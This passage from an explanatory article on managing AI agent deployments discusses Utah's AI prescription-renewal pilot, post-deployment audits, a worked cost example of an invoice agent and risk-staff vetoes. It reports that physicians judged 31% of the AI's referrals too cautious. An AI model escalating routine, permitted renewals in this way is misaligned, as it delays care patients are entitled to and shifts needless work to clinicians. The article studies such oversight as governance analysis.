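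The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the results from the old version would then be weaker evidence about the new one. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may make large changes after approval with less scrutiny than they faced at first. One safeguard is to restart the count of cases after any important update, though a vendor may then delay an update that would fix errors.

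### Audit the results

An audit after deployment can show whether the savings were real. Harris and colleagues say most organizations, at least in Britain, lack well-developed audits of completed investments. Two of the six organizations they studied, both Nordic food manufacturers, had such audits, which compared actual performance, especially profit, with the original estimates. Even these audits could miss harm that doesn't reduce profit.

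Suppose a company replaces three employees, who each cost €45,000 a year, with an AI agent that processes invoices for €40,000 a year. The company expects to gain €95,000 a year. An auditor who checks the payroll will confirm the savings. But the remaining staff may spend 900 hours correcting the agent's work, at a cost of €36,000. If the company also loses €30,000 in duplicate payments and pays a temporary worker €25,000 to handle suppliers' complaints, only €4,000 of the gain is left.

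Unless the company starts measuring rework, complaints and reversed decisions before it buys the agent, it won't know whether they rose. Ward and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each expected benefit and using the business case as the basis for a later review. A company could do the same for each expected loss, so that someone has to explain why if complaints double.

Complaints and reversals don't capture cases where people never learn that a decision was wrong. To find those cases, claims staff could decide a random sample of closed claims again without seeing the agent's answer. The sample should include rejected claims that nobody appealed and some claims that people decided before the company bought the agent, since people make mistakes too.

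Utah requires monthly reports from the companies in its pilots and says it verifies the key figures. It also looked at safety before benefits. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because most of the benefit measurements were due later. A company under pressure for ROI will probably look at benefits before safety.

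An audit can come too late to change anything, because going back is expensive once clerks have left and the company has redesigned its work around an AI agent. An audit has more influence if the company withholds part of the project's funding until it sees the audit's results.

### Give risk staff a veto

A regulator is harder to ignore when its signature is required than when it can only advise. Utah's AI office can't approve a pilot unless the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs. Doctronic's pilot didn't need a signature from the state's Medical Licensing Board. In an April 2026 letter, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing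 every refill.

The board gained some influence. It set up a working group that now meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals, but the board still can't stop them.

The person who holds a veto may not be independent. For example, the AI office and the licensing division both belong to the Department of Commerce. A company has a similar problem if its head of risk reports to the executive who wants the agent. Department managers may also avoid the veto by buying small subscriptions that the committee never reviews.

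Risk staff can also be too cautious, because they may get the blame for a failure but no credit for savings. A company can limit this by requiring them to give a written reason for a veto within a fixed time and by letting the chief executive overrule it in writing. The company should probably give the veto to risk staff rather than to auditors, who would otherwise have to audit a project they had helped to approve.

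### How the methods affect the two choices

| Method | Which system the company buys | How much review it pays for | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating losses and the value of review | Can make a risky agent less attractive, but helps an assistive tool more if finance also values saved time | Gives reviewers a figure to set against their pay | The estimate depends on guesses or on someone with a stake in the result |
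| Joint budget | Adds the cost of review to the agent's price | Prevents cuts without a new decision | Reviewers keep their jobs but get too much work |
| Staged autonomy | Lets the company postpone the choice | Reduces review only as evidence accumulates | Too few cases, or an update that makes them out of date |
| Audit after deployment | Affects the next purchase more than this one | Can show that review was too thin or unnecessary | The audit counts only payroll, or comes too late |
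| Veto | Can block an agent altogether | Can make review a condition of approval | Managers avoid the veto, or risk staff block useful projects |

Most of these methods support review more than they support assistive tools. In the claims office, the agent is still far ahead of the tool on finance's figures even when the agent's price includes the reviewers' pay.

Under staged autonomy, an agent in shadow mode is in effect an assistive tool, and the company can keep using it that way if it never passes the tests for more autonomy. This works only if the project is viable without the job cuts. When the business case counts the salaries the agent will save in its final stage, every month of full review looks like a delay. Finance can reduce that pressure by counting, at each stage, only the savings possible with the review that stage requires.
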